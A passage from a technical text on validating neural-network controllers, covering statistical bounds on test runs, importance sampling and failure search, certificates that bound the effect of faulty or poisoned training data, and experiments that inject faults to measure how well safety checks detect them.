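|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 10,000 | 0 | 1.63% | 0.046% |
| Reactor | 34,980 | about 45 | 1.0% | 0.18% |
| Impact wrench | 35,000 | about 700 | 2.9% | 2.2% |

For the reactor and the wrench, a failure means that the network departed from the optimiser, not that anything unsafe happened.

Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, use the exact calculation to plan a test. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail, a tester needs 459 runs without a failure, compared with 26,492 under the two-sided Hoeffding inequality. Allowing up to four failures raises the requirement to about 1,160 runs. These numbers don't depend on how many state variables the plant has.

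If a tester tries several controllers and keeps one that passes, that controller is more likely to have passed by luck. Karg and colleagues correct for this by dividing δ by the number of controllers. Ten controllers tested on the same starting states and disturbances then need 688 runs each instead of 459.

Repeating the same test causes a similar problem. If a network fails validation, Hertneck and colleagues add runs and check again, up to a maximum number of runs. With δ = 0.01, each attempt has up to a 0.5% chance of producing a lower limit that is too high. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one does so could reach 5%. The tester can avoid this by fixing the maximum number of attempts in advance and dividing δ by it.

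An upper limit of 0.046% on the failure rate does not rule out serious faults. If a fault causes a failure in one run in 10,000, the chance that it never appears in 10,000 runs is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. To see it at least once with 95% probability, the tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 runs, and for 99% about 46,000. In a million runs, a fleet would have about 100 failures from this fault.

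### Where the runs start

These limits apply to runs that start from the test distribution. If a dangerous situation makes up 0.01% of test runs but 1% of runs in operation, it contributes 100 times as much to the failure rate in operation as in testing.

Hertneck and colleagues drew the reactor's starting states evenly from all states for which the optimiser had a solution. This sample covers unusual states, but it doesn't give the failure rate in normal operation, when the reactor would probably spend most of its time near the desired state.

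Drawing test states from the training data makes faults harder to find where the data is sparse, which is also where the network is least well trained. Suppose a recording of 100,000 driving states contains only five above 25 m/s. The network has almost nothing else to learn from at those speeds, so one wrong command among the five could have a large effect. If the tester draws 10,000 starting states at random from the recording, with replacement, there is a 61% chance that none of them is above 25 m/s.

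Nubert and colleagues trained their network on random states, which covered the whole range, and on states from simulated runs, which covered the areas that matter most in operation. A tester can combine sources in the same way but should draw new states, using records of real operation or a description of the intended use to decide how common each situation is.

### Putting more runs where failures are likely

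Suppose emergency braking makes up 0.1% of runs in operation, and a fault causes a crash in a tenth of those. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary runs miss the fault 37% of the time. But 50 runs that all start in emergency braking miss it only 0.5% of the time, because 0.9⁵⁰ is 0.005.

Stratified sampling uses this by fixing the number of runs in each region and weighting the results, as in an audit of training targets. Here, each region's weight is its share of operation, and the estimate remains valid if those shares are correct and the runs within each region are random. If the tester believes that emergency braking makes up 0.01% of operation when it makes up 0.1%, its contribution to the estimate will be ten times too low, however many runs the tester makes.

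Importance sampling draws starting states from a distribution that favours dangerous ones, then corrects for the bias by weighting each failure. The weight is the starting state's probability in operation divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

For example, the tester could start half of 10,000 runs in emergency braking and draw the other half from ordinary operation. Emergency states then appear 500.5 times as often as in operation, so each failure in an emergency state is given a weight of 1/500.5. About 500 runs fail, so the estimated failure rate is (500 × 1/500.5)/10,000, or about one in 10,000, which is correct.

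Half of the runs are ordinary, in case the guess about where failures occur is wrong. The table compares a fault in emergency braking with an equally common fault elsewhere.

| Method, with 10,000 runs | Chance of missing the fault in emergency braking | Chance of missing the fault elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 37% | 37% |
| Stratified, half in emergency braking | almost 0% | 61% |
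| Importance sampling, half from ordinary operation | almost 0% | 61% |
| Importance sampling, all in emergency braking | almost 0% | 100% |

If the test distribution gives a dangerous region too little probability, but not zero, a rare failure there can have a very large weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare failures of language models, warns that estimates can then vary wildly or collapse, even though the test produces more failures than before.

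Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a limit that holds for a finite number of weighted runs. The exact binomial calculation doesn't apply, because each result is now a weight instead of 0 or 1. If a fraction α of the runs comes from the suspected region and the rest from ordinary operation, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

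Z̄ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

N is the number of runs, and Z̄ and V are the mean and variance of the weighted results, with passes counting as zero. In the emergency-braking example, W is 2. At 99% confidence, the three terms are about 0.010%, 0.001% and 0.247%, so the limit is 0.26%.

This is worse than ordinary sampling, where one failure in 10,000 runs gives an exact limit of 0.066%. The last term allows for failures outside the suspected region, which carry the largest weights and may not have appeared yet. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of runs. At a million runs, both methods give a limit of about 0.0126%, and beyond that importance sampling gives the lower limit. With fewer runs, the main advantage of importance sampling is that it finds the fault.

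One experiment by Dietrich and colleagues closely resembles the braking car. They took a set of starting states from which a car decelerating at 8 m/s² should be able to avoid the vehicle ahead. To imitate an error in the model, they simulated a car that decelerated at only 3 m/s². About 0.85% of the starting states led to a collision, all in a small region near the edge of the set. Importance sampling approached this rate faster than ordinary sampling.

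In the second experiment, a quadrotor had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, importance sampling gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate and the binomial calculation gave 1.43%. The true rate was about 1.37%. The quadrotor used a conventional controller, but the method would work equally well for a neural one because it needs only a simulator and a pass criterion.

Calculating the weights also requires knowing the probability of every test condition. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that these probabilities are rarely available in realistic tests of autonomous systems. Without them, a tester can still search for failures but can't calculate how common they are.

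### Searching for failures

A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares two search methods with random sampling on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The planner uses a hierarchy of rules and an optimiser instead of imitating training targets. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while sensor noise distorts that vehicle's apparent position.

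Adaptive stress testing trains a second controller to choose the noise, rewarding it for causing a collision and for using noise that is likely to occur. Diffusion-based failure sampling generates many noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains its generator on them and repeats. Both methods had 1,000 training runs before the comparison.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision |
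|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Random sampling alone would have given an upper limit of 0.23% at 99% confidence. The searches were designed to find harmful noise, so the collisions don't contradict this limit. Neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is an estimate of how often the truck would crash in traffic.

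Adaptive stress testing found collisions with little compute, but they tended to follow one pattern. Diffusion-based sampling found fewer but more varied collisions, caused by noise about as likely as the noise in the random runs. Avoiding four of its nine collisions would have required the truck to brake harder than it physically could, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They also chose the noise model as an upper limit on how noisy the sensors may be, rather than measuring real sensor noise, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a real truck.

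Each collision that a search finds is a counterexample that the tester can replay and trace to its cause. A search that finds no collisions doesn't provide a confidence level, because its runs are not a random sample. A tester who wants both counterexamples and a confidence level should run the search first, correct the causes of any collisions, and then estimate the failure rate from new random runs.

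A search also needs a score that gets worse as the search approaches a failure. With the original faulty targets, the braking car stops 5 − 0.0375v² metres before the obstacle, so the remaining distance shrinks steadily with speed. A search that minimises this distance will soon reach speeds at which the car crashes. If the engineer corrects the targets except between 29.5 and 30 m/s, and the network learns this narrow exception, the car stops 5 metres before the obstacle at every other speed. The score then cannot guide the search towards the faulty range. A random sample of 10,000 speeds would still include about 167 in that range.

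### Choosing what counts as a pass

A tester should therefore score each run by the plant's behavior and by comparison with an independent reference, and report agreement with the training targets separately. The simulator's parameters should come from measurements, such as a brake test, not from the files that produced the targets. Keeping the two results separate helps show what kind of fault is present.

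| | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Network agrees with targets | no fault visible in this run | possible target fault, or a failure that no controller could avoid |
| Network disagrees with targets | harmless copying error, or a target fault that the network did not learn | probable copying error |

Scoring the outcome also takes less computation, because the tester doesn't have to run the optimiser at every step. The tester still needs the independent reference to detect faults that don't cause an accident, such as braking much too early.

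Karg and colleagues tested a neural controller for a kite that tows a boat, with random wind and measurement noise. They replace the pass-or-fail result with a measurement, such as the largest or average violation of any limit during a run. A tester can rank the runs by this measurement, discard a fixed number of the worst and use the worst remaining value as a bound that future runs will rarely exceed. The same binomial calculation gives the number of runs required. They also suggest using the average cost of a run, but a cost taken from the optimiser includes any mistake in the optimiser's objective.

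Measurements can reveal a fault before it causes an accident. On the short test track, where the braking car never exceeded 11 m/s, every run ended without a collision. But the correct targets would make the car stop 5 metres before the obstacle at every speed, while the faulty ones leave 4.1 metres at 5 m/s and only 0.5 metres at 11 m/s. If the car must stop at least 4.5 metres before the obstacle to pass, it fails at every speed above about 3.7 m/s, so a few runs on the short track are enough to expose the fault.

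## Bounding what data faults can do to the trained controller

Closed-loop proofs and statistical tests check one trained network. If the team relabels the data and retrains, it gets a different network and must repeat the checks. A certificate over datasets instead shows that training on any dataset a fault model allows would produce a controller with a stated property, such as stability.

A certificate over datasets is much stronger than a proof about the one network that came out of training, but it isn't always necessary. If a closed-loop proof with a sound property and plant model covers the network in use, faults in its training data can't make it violate that property. A certificate over datasets is useful if the team expects to retrain the controller, or wants to know how accurate the targets must be before paying for them. It can also help when the network is too complicated for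 a closed-loop proof.

### A controller with a single gain

Suppose the plant has one state variable x, which should be zero, and follows

xₙ₊₁ = 1.2xₙ + uₙ

Without control, x grows by 20% per step. The controller's command is u = −kx, so each step multiplies x by 1.2 − k. The loop is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1, that is, if the gain k is between 0.2 and 2.2.

The training states are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The correct gain is 0.5, so the correct targets are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Least squares chooses the gain that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the commands −kxᵢ and the targets uᵢ:

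k = −Σxᵢuᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 5/10 = 0.5

If target i is wrong by eᵢ, k changes by −Σxᵢeᵢ/10. Under a bounded fault model, in which no error exceeds e in size, the largest possible change is (2 + 1 + 1 + 2)e/10 = 0.6e, which occurs when every error has size e and pushes the gain in the same direction. The gain can fall by 0.3 before it reaches the limit of 0.2, so every permitted dataset gives a stable loop if e is below 0.5. This bound on e is exact, because e = 0.5 permits the targets 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, which give k = 0.2, and x then never shrinks.

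Under a worst-case model, which limits the number of wrong targets instead, the result depends on which targets are wrong.

| Fault | Learned gain | Factor per step | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.7 | stable |
| sign reversed at x = 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | stable |
| signs reversed at x = 1 and x = −1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | stable |
| sign reversed at x = 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | unstable |
| every target 0.8 too high | 0.5 | 0.7 | stable |

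Reversing the sign of the target at x = 2 changes the gain four times as much as reversing the one at x = 1, because both the state and the error are twice as large. Reversing that one sign can therefore make the loop unstable even though reversing two others can't. A constant offset doesn't change the gain, because its effects at positive and negative states cancel.

More data helps against a fixed number of faults. If the dataset contains each state ten times, reversing one target at x = 2 lowers the gain by only 0.04. The loop then stays stable with any 7 of the 40 signs reversed, but 8 reversals can destabilize it by lowering the gain to 0.18. The limit on e doesn't improve, because errors in all 40 targets can still shift the gain in the same direction, by up to 0.6e in total.

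Suppose the verifier has only the recorded targets, which give a gain of k = 0.4, and each target may be wrong by up to e. The correct targets would give a gain within 0.6e of 0.4. But if someone labels the same states again, with new errors of up to e, each new target can differ from the recorded one by up to 2e, and the new gain can differ from 0.4 by up to 1.2e. To guarantee stability after relabelling, e must be below 0.17.

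Stability is also a weak guarantee. With e = 0.4, the gain could be as low as 0.26. The loop would still be stable, but x would take about 11 steps to halve, compared with 2 at the correct gain.

### Bounding the weights during training

A neural network's trained weights usually have no simple formula, so *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) bounds them during training. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight, both starting at the weight's initial value. For each batch, the program bounds the gradient of the loss over all weights within the current limits and all permitted changes to up to n examples in the batch. It then moves the limits far enough apart to include the result of every possible training step.

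After training, the program bounds the network's output for a given input over all weights within the limits. If the lowest possible score for "brake" is above the highest possible score for "hold", no permitted dataset would change the command in that state. The whole process typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

The limits are always valid, but they can be far too wide. Suppose the single gain starts at 0 and learns by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, using half the average squared error as its loss. Each step changes k to

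k − 0.1 × (2.5k − 1.25 + r)

where r is the effect of the wrong targets and lies between −1.5e and 1.5e. A high gain makes the bracket larger, so the step pulls it back down. The method loses this connection when it updates the limits. It combines the highest gain with the slope for the lowest gain, although no single training run could have both. The table shows the result for e = 0.1.

| Training steps | Gains that training can produce | Limits from the method |
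|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.03 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.44 to 0.56 | −4.6 to 5.6 |

After 5 training steps, the limits prove that the loop is stable for every permitted dataset. After 10, they no longer prove this, even though the actual gains have moved further from instability. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The limits also widen with larger networks.

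In one experiment, a steering network was trained on five driving videos, then its final layers were retrained on a sixth video with difficult lighting, whose steering labels were assumed to be possibly wrong. In one case, up to 300 labels per batch could each be off by 0.01. The method bounded the network's average squared error and its steering angle for individual images, but did not calculate where the car would go.

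In another experiment, the researchers taught a network for retinal scans to recognise an additional disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's as long as fewer than about 600 of the 3,000 new disease images in each batch could have wrong labels. These limits apply to each batch, not the whole dataset. If a dataset may contain 260 wrong targets and nobody knows where they are, the verifier has to allow for all 260 being in the same batch.

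*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the same framework to examples added to or removed from the dataset, which matters for fault models that include missing or duplicated examples.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the excess width by describing the permitted data changes, every training step and the final test in a single optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst outcome that any permitted dataset can cause. The method is sound, meaning every guarantee it gives is true, and complete, meaning it finds the guarantee whenever one exists. Abstract Gradient Training is sound but not complete. The exact problem is so hard to solve that the experiments cover only small, linear models.

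Both methods also assume fixed initial weights and a fixed order of examples. If the team retrains with a different random seed, the certificate no longer applies, even if the data is the same.

### Exact certificates for wrong labels

The calculation for the single gain was easy because the learned command is a weighted sum of the targets. In state x, the command is Σ(x·xᵢ/10)uᵢ. The weights x·xᵢ/10 depend only on the states, and we can use them to find which wrong targets would change the command the most.

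As the number of units per layer grows towards infinity, training a network on squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression, whose predictions are also weighted sums of the targets. The weights come from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) used this kernel to derive the first exact certificates against wrong labels for sufficiently wide networks. For a given input, such a certificate determines whether any set of up to r wrong labels could change the predicted class. The paper also certifies sets of inputs together, which can give a better result because a single wrong label can change only one of two predictions that depend on different labels.

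The calculation was practical only for datasets with a few hundred labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) found conditions under which it takes far less time, and applied it to common image datasets (*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*).

These certificates are exact for infinitely wide networks, but a real controller may be narrow. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, have 50 units per layer. To apply the certificates to such a network, the verifier would also have to bound the difference between the network's commands and those of the infinitely wide one.

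### Letting several networks vote

A simpler way to limit the effect of wrong targets is to divide the data into separate parts, train one network on each, and choose the command by vote among the networks. Each example influences only one network, so one wrong target can change at most one vote. The division must not depend on the targets, or a wrong target could affect two parts.

Suppose an engineer divides the 10,000 braking examples among 100 networks. In some state, 80 vote "brake" and 20 vote "hold", and "brake" wins ties. Faults have to change at least 31 votes to change the result. Each example trains only one network, so a wrong target can change at most one vote. The command is therefore certain to stay the same with up to 30 wrong targets, or 0.3% of the data. In general, if n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the two leading commands and the winner also wins ties, the command stays the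 same with up to (n₁ − n₂)/2 wrong targets, rounded down.

This limit assumes that one wrong target is always enough to change a network's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues improve the limit by calculating how many faults each network can withstand. If each of the 100 networks needs at least three wrong targets to change its vote, changing 31 votes takes at least 93 faults, so the command can withstand 92. With more than two commands, a program has to search for the combination of vote changes that would change the command with the fewest faults. The researchers show that it can do this efficiently.

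In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, ten infinitely wide networks with the improved calculation withstood up to 26.5% more wrong labels, at the median, than 1,000 networks with the simple calculation. Using fewer networks matters for a controller, which has to run every voting network within one control period.

Voting can still give better guarantees than bounding the weights. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues compared their method with published results for 3,000 voting networks on images of handwritten digits, and found no setting in which theirs certified a higher accuracy. Their method's advantage is that it needs only one network and doesn't change how that network learns.

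### From a certified command to a safe run

All of these network methods certify predictions or average errors. To certify closed-loop behaviour, the verifier also has to consider how each command affects later states.

Suppose the plant and the controller are deterministic and a run visits 50 states, where the voting margin ranges from 4 to 30 wrong targets. With any 4 targets changed, the controller gives the same command in the first state, so the plant reaches the same second state, and this repeats until the run ends. If the original run was safe, the new run is safe too. This argument covers only one starting state. A proof for a whole region of starting states needs the same guarantee in every state the plant could reach from that region.

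In offline reinforcement learning, a controller learns from a fixed recording of states, commands and rewards, without trying out commands of its own. *COPA* (2022), a framework for this setting, offers three ways to combine the decisions of several trained controllers. For each, it certifies that the command in a given state would stay the same if part of the recording were corrupted, and it gives a lower limit on the total reward of a run.

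*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives similar guarantees using differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any single part of the data can influence the result. The guarantees cover corruption of either single steps or whole recorded runs, and they bound the expected total reward.

A lower bound on expected reward accounts for the plant's behaviour over time, but it doesn't prove safety. If a safe run earns 100 points and a crash earns 0, an expected reward of at least 95 allows up to 5% of runs to end in a crash.

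### Errors in the data that describe the plant

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) certifies closed-loop stability for every permitted dataset. But its data describes the plant and contains no training targets. The data consists of measured states, the commands applied, and possibly inaccurate measurements of how fast the state was changing.

The researchers assume that the plant follows x′ = A·Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix. They use least squares to compute an estimate Â of A, then train a controller network φ and a Lyapunov function network V together. A Lyapunov function is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the plant moves. It resembles a barrier certificate, but it shows that the plant settles at the desired state, not just that it avoids unsafe ones.

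If Â were exact, it would be enough for V to decrease under the estimated plant. To allow for measurement errors, Hu and colleagues require a stronger condition. When a single number Δ limits the combined size of the errors, it is

2·∇V·Â·Z + α·Δ²·|∇V|² + |G·Z|²/α < 0

Here Z is evaluated at the controller's own command, and G is the matrix that least squares uses to turn the measurements into Â. The first term is twice the rate at which V changes under the estimated plant. Errors can add at most 2·Δ·|∇V|·|G·Z| to it. The other two terms together are at least that large, because 2pq ≤ αp² + q²/α for any positive α. The condition therefore guarantees that V decreases for every plant that could have produced the data. Training also adjusts α to keep these two terms small.

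In one example, a controller with 50 hidden units balances an inverted pendulum. Hu and colleagues estimated the plant from 50 simulated measurements, with errors of up to 0.01 in each component. A solver proved the condition for a wide range of angles and speeds, except in a small region around the upright position, where they used a separate calculation. That calculation relies on a maximum taken over sampled states, which could be lower than the true maximum. The margin was wide, however, since the calculation allowed a radius of up to 0.21 and the region's radius was 0.05.

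The limit Δ grows with the square root of the number of measurements, from 0.1 for 50 measurements to about 0.45 for 1,000. Hu and colleagues report that this makes larger datasets harder to certify, although they certified datasets of up to 1,000 measurements. As with the single gain, errors don't average out in a bounded model.

A verifier may have to allow for errors in the plant data and the training targets together. If the plant's factor in the single-gain example could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, instead of exactly 1.2, the gain has to lie between 0.3 and 2.1 to guarantee stability, and the limit on e falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

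### Small errors with a large effect

*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara et al., 2026) measured how much harm deliberate changes to control data can do. It tested PID and LQR controllers, not neural networks. These two conventional types have only a few adjustable numbers, which engineers often tune from recorded data. Controllers tuned on the altered data drove normally but failed under particular disturbances.

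The researchers tested cruise control in a driving simulator by having a vehicle ahead speed up and slow down. With accelerations of 3.5 to 5 m/s², the altered controllers crashed in every test. With accelerations of up to 3 m/s², the altered PID controller crashed in 33% of tests and the altered LQR controller in 78%. Controllers tuned on the original data never crashed.

In lane keeping, the altered controllers let the car cross the lane marking by 62% (PID) and 43% (LQR) of its width. The original controllers stayed at 0%, but only because the researchers had chosen a disturbance that just brought the car to the marking. In tests with two small robots, the altered controller crashed in half the runs at the mildest disturbance and in every run at the two stronger disturbances.

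These failures were hard to find by testing. A search tool for dangerous driving manoeuvres found one crash with the PID cruise controller and none with the LQR cruise controller after running for 15 hours on each. At each step, the tool picked the action that brought the cars closest to a collision, but the failure could occur only after the danger had decreased for a while.

The changes to the data could be very small. The table shows the largest factor, converted from decibels, by which the LQR lane-keeping system amplified a regular oscillation. With unchanged data, the factor was 1.

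| Largest change, relative to the largest recorded value | 10% of data altered | 50% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Random errors of this size would probably have had little effect.

Burbano and colleagues tested two defences. The first, regularisation, penalises large values during tuning. It reduced the amplification in three of the four systems but left it at about 5.2 in the LQR cruise controller.

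The second, robust optimisation, builds the certificate into the design of an LQR controller. It looks for the controller that performs best on the recorded data while keeping amplification below a chosen limit for every dataset within a distance ε of the recorded one. This gives infinitely many conditions, one for each possible dataset. The matrix S-lemma, a theorem from control theory, reduces them to a single condition that standard software can handle. In several simulations with this defence, altered data no longer led to crashes, and the controller responded much like the original one.

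This guarantee covers closed-loop behaviour, but only for linear controllers and linear plant models, and only if no recorded value is wrong by more than ε.

### Choosing the bound

Every certificate over datasets depends on an assumed limit on the data faults. If the single-gain controller's targets are wrong by at most 0.3, the gain is at least 0.32 and the loop is stable. If they are actually wrong by 0.7, the calculation for 0.3 is still correct, but the gain could be as low as 0.08.

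An audit can provide evidence for the limit on faults, but that limit may be higher than the certificate can cover. The earlier audit, which found 6 errors in 500 targets, is consistent with about 260 wrong targets among the 10,000 braking examples. Under the simple calculation, 100 voting networks can withstand at most 50 faults, even if they all agree. Withstanding 260 would take at least 520 networks, each trained on only about 19 examples.

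A high margin also doesn't mean the command is correct. The wrong deceleration of 8 m/s² affects examples in every part of the braking data, so all 100 networks would probably learn to brake too late. At 20 m/s and 40 metres, they might vote unanimously for "hold". The certificate would then show that about 50 further wrong targets couldn't change this command, even though the car needs to brake immediately.

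For a fault like this, the verifier can get a more useful answer by describing the fault's cause instead of counting wrong targets. Suppose the labelling program may assume any deceleration a from 5 to 8 m/s², but the car's real deceleration is 5 m/s². At 30 m/s, a network that copies the targets exactly starts braking 450/a + 5 metres from the obstacle. The car needs 90 metres to stop, so a can be at most about 5.29. Lower speeds allow a larger error. The certificate therefore fails for the full range from 5 to 8, but it would hold at speeds up to 30 m/s if the program's figure exceeded the car's real deceleration by no more than about 0.29 m/s².

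## Measuring how many injected faults the checks catch

The certificate over datasets failed for the braking car when the labelling program could assume any deceleration from 5 to 8 m/s². The team can still estimate how often its planned checks would stop a controller made unsafe by such a fault. It injects known faults into the data, trains controllers on the faulty data and counts how many of the unsafe ones pass the checks.

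### The procedure

1. Draw faults at random from a fault model whose kinds, locations and rates have evidence behind them.
2. Inject each fault into a dataset that is otherwise as clean as the team can make it.
3. Train several networks on each faulty dataset with different random seeds, and train networks with the same seeds on the clean dataset.
4. Use an independent closed-loop reference to decide which controllers are unsafe.
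5. Mix all the controllers together, remove any sign of which ones carry a fault, and run the planned checks on each.
6. Count the unsafe controllers that pass.

How many faults the checks catch depends on where the team injects them. Suppose the team wants to imitate the wrong data sheet, which gives 8 m/s² instead of 5. In a real project, the 8 would also enter the held-out targets and perhaps the plant model used in the proof. If the team changes only the training file, the held-out targets and the proof still use 5, so both expose a fault that they would have missed in practice. The team should instead change the data sheet and regenerate everything that depends on it, except the reference.

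The reference has to be closed-loop because a network's agreement with recorded commands doesn't reliably predict how well it drives. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) mentions driving networks that did very well in open-loop evaluation but worse in closed loop, probably because they had learned shortcuts from the car's past motion. For the braking car, the reference is a simple formula that uses the measured deceleration. For a complicated plant, it will be a simulation, which can also miss unsafe controllers. But the team knows where it put each fault and can start thousands of simulation runs there, an advantage the blind checks don't have.

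The team should also set the time limits and pass criteria before it starts. If it improves a check after seeing what the check missed, it needs to draw new faults for the next score.

### A worked example

Suppose the team draws the assumed deceleration evenly from 5 to 8 m/s², the networks copy their targets exactly, and the car may travel at up to 30 m/s. The team plans only one check, a series of test drives with the real brakes at up to 20 m/s.

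| Assumed deceleration | Share of faults | At up to 30 m/s | In the test drives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5.29 m/s² | 10% | always stops in time | passes | safe despite the fault |
| 5.29 to 5.71 m/s² | 14% | can hit the obstacle | passes | missed |
| 5.71 to 8 m/s² | 76% | can hit the obstacle | hits the obstacle | caught |

The test drives catch 76 of every 90 unsafe controllers, or about 84%. Safe controllers need a separate count because including them can lower or raise this figure. Dividing the catches by all the faults gives 76%, while counting every safe controller that passes as a success gives 86%. The distortion grows when most faults are harmless, as random swaps usually are for this car. If 140 of 200 faults leave the controller safe and the checks catch 30 of the 60 unsafe controllers, the detection rate is 50%, but the other two calculations give 15% and 85%.

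A check may also reject a controller that is safe despite its fault. This is a correct detection if the check examines the training targets, since they are wrong, but a false alarm if the check tries to prove collision avoidance.

### Why some controllers need clean data

The networks trained on clean data show how many controllers are unsafe for reasons unrelated to the injected faults, such as an unlucky random seed. If 30 of 100 controllers trained on faulty data are unsafe, but so are 25 of 100 trained on clean data, the score mostly measures how well the checks detect bad training. To help separate the causes, the team can use the same seeds for both groups and count a controller trained on faulty data only if its clean-data partner is safe.

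Testing safe controllers trained on clean data also shows whether a check rejects too much. Earlier, a proof that put all speeds from 10 to 20 m/s into one box failed even for the corrected braking controller. That proof would reject every controller in this experiment, safe or unsafe. If 59 safe controllers all pass a check, its false-alarm rate is below 5% at 95% confidence. If only 20 are tested and all pass, the upper limit is 14%.

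### What 59 out of 59 supports

Suppose the checks catch all 59 unsafe controllers, each trained with a different, independently drawn fault. If the true detection rate were 95%, the chance of catching all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and it would be smaller for any lower rate. The team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the checks catch at least 95% of the faults that make the controller unsafe. With 58 out of 58, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high to support that claim.

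Misses lower the limit quickly. The table uses the same exact, one-sided binomial calculation as for test runs, at 95% confidence.

| Unsafe controllers | Missed | Lower limit on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 59 | 1 | 92.2% |
| 59 | 2 | 89.7% |
| 93 | 1 | 95.0% |
| 124 | 2 | 95.0% |

As with repeated test runs, if the team sees a miss among the first 59 controllers and then adds 34 more to try to reach 95%, the stated confidence is no longer correct.

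Training more networks on the same fault with different random seeds doesn't increase the number of faults tested. Suppose the team draws 12 faults, trains five networks on each, and the checks reject all 60 networks. If the checks always give the same result for all five networks trained on a fault, the experiment has only 12 independent results, and the lower limit on the catch rate is 78%. A simple rule is to count each fault once, and to count it as caught only if the checks reject every unsafe controller trained on it.

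The 95% also applies only to faults drawn from the same fault model. Suppose the team had drawn the assumed deceleration from 7 to 8 m/s² instead of 5 to 8. The test drives would then catch every fault in that range, so a result of 59 out of 59 would be correct. But a data sheet that gives 5.5 m/s² falls outside the range. A car that brakes according to that figure passes the test drives at 20 m/s, but when driving at 30 m/s it is still moving at about 5.6 m/s when it hits the obstacle.

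The detection rate differs from the probability that an accepted controller is safe, which also depends on how many controllers were unsafe before the checks. Suppose the checks catch 95% of unsafe controllers and accept all the safe ones. If 200 of 1,000 controllers are unsafe, 10 of them pass along with 800 safe ones, so about 1% of the accepted controllers are unsafe. If 900 are unsafe, 45 pass along with 100 safe ones, so about 31% of the accepted controllers are unsafe.

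### How pooling hides a blind spot

Suppose a team's checks catch 295 of 300 unsafe controllers. The pooled detection rate is 98.3%, with a lower 95% confidence limit of about 96.5%. But the five missed controllers were the only ones in the experiment trained on saturated outputs, where the logger had cut off hard braking commands. At 95% confidence, the detection rate for this fault is at most 45%, and it may be zero. If the next dataset comes from a vehicle with the same faulty logger, the pooled rate can't be used to estimate how many unsafe controllers the checks will catch.

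The team should therefore report the catch rate for each kind of fault separately. To show with 95% confidence that the checks catch at least 95% of the unsafe controllers produced by one kind, the team needs to test 59 of them with no misses. To show this for four kinds with 95% joint confidence, it needs to test 86 of each, again with no misses. A pooled rate is still useful if the proportions of each kind in the experiment match those in real data, but the evidence for the real proportions is usually weak.

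### Experiments on faulty training data

Most published injection experiments measure how much a fault harms a network, not whether a safety check would detect it. *TF-DM* (Narayanan and Pattabiraman, 2021) describes a tool that injects data faults into machine-learning programs written with the TensorFlow 2 software library. *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (Chan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2021) used the tool to mislabel, repeat or delete randomly chosen examples. The experiments changed 10% to 80% of the data, or up to 50% for repetitions.

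The datasets contained handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs, and German traffic signs in 43 classes. The researchers trained seven kinds of network on each and evaluated every configuration 20 times. Their measure, accuracy delta, is

(inputs that the clean network gets right and the faulty one gets wrong) / (inputs that the clean network gets right)

If a clean network classifies 900 images correctly and the faulty one misclassifies 90 of these, the accuracy delta is 10%. Comparing each network with its own clean version separates the damage caused by the faults from weaknesses the network already had.

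They also tested an ensemble, in which all seven networks vote. The table shows the ensemble's accuracy, with the best single network's accuracy in brackets.

| Fault | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% (99.0%) | 90.3% (92.8%) | 92.4% (94.7%) |
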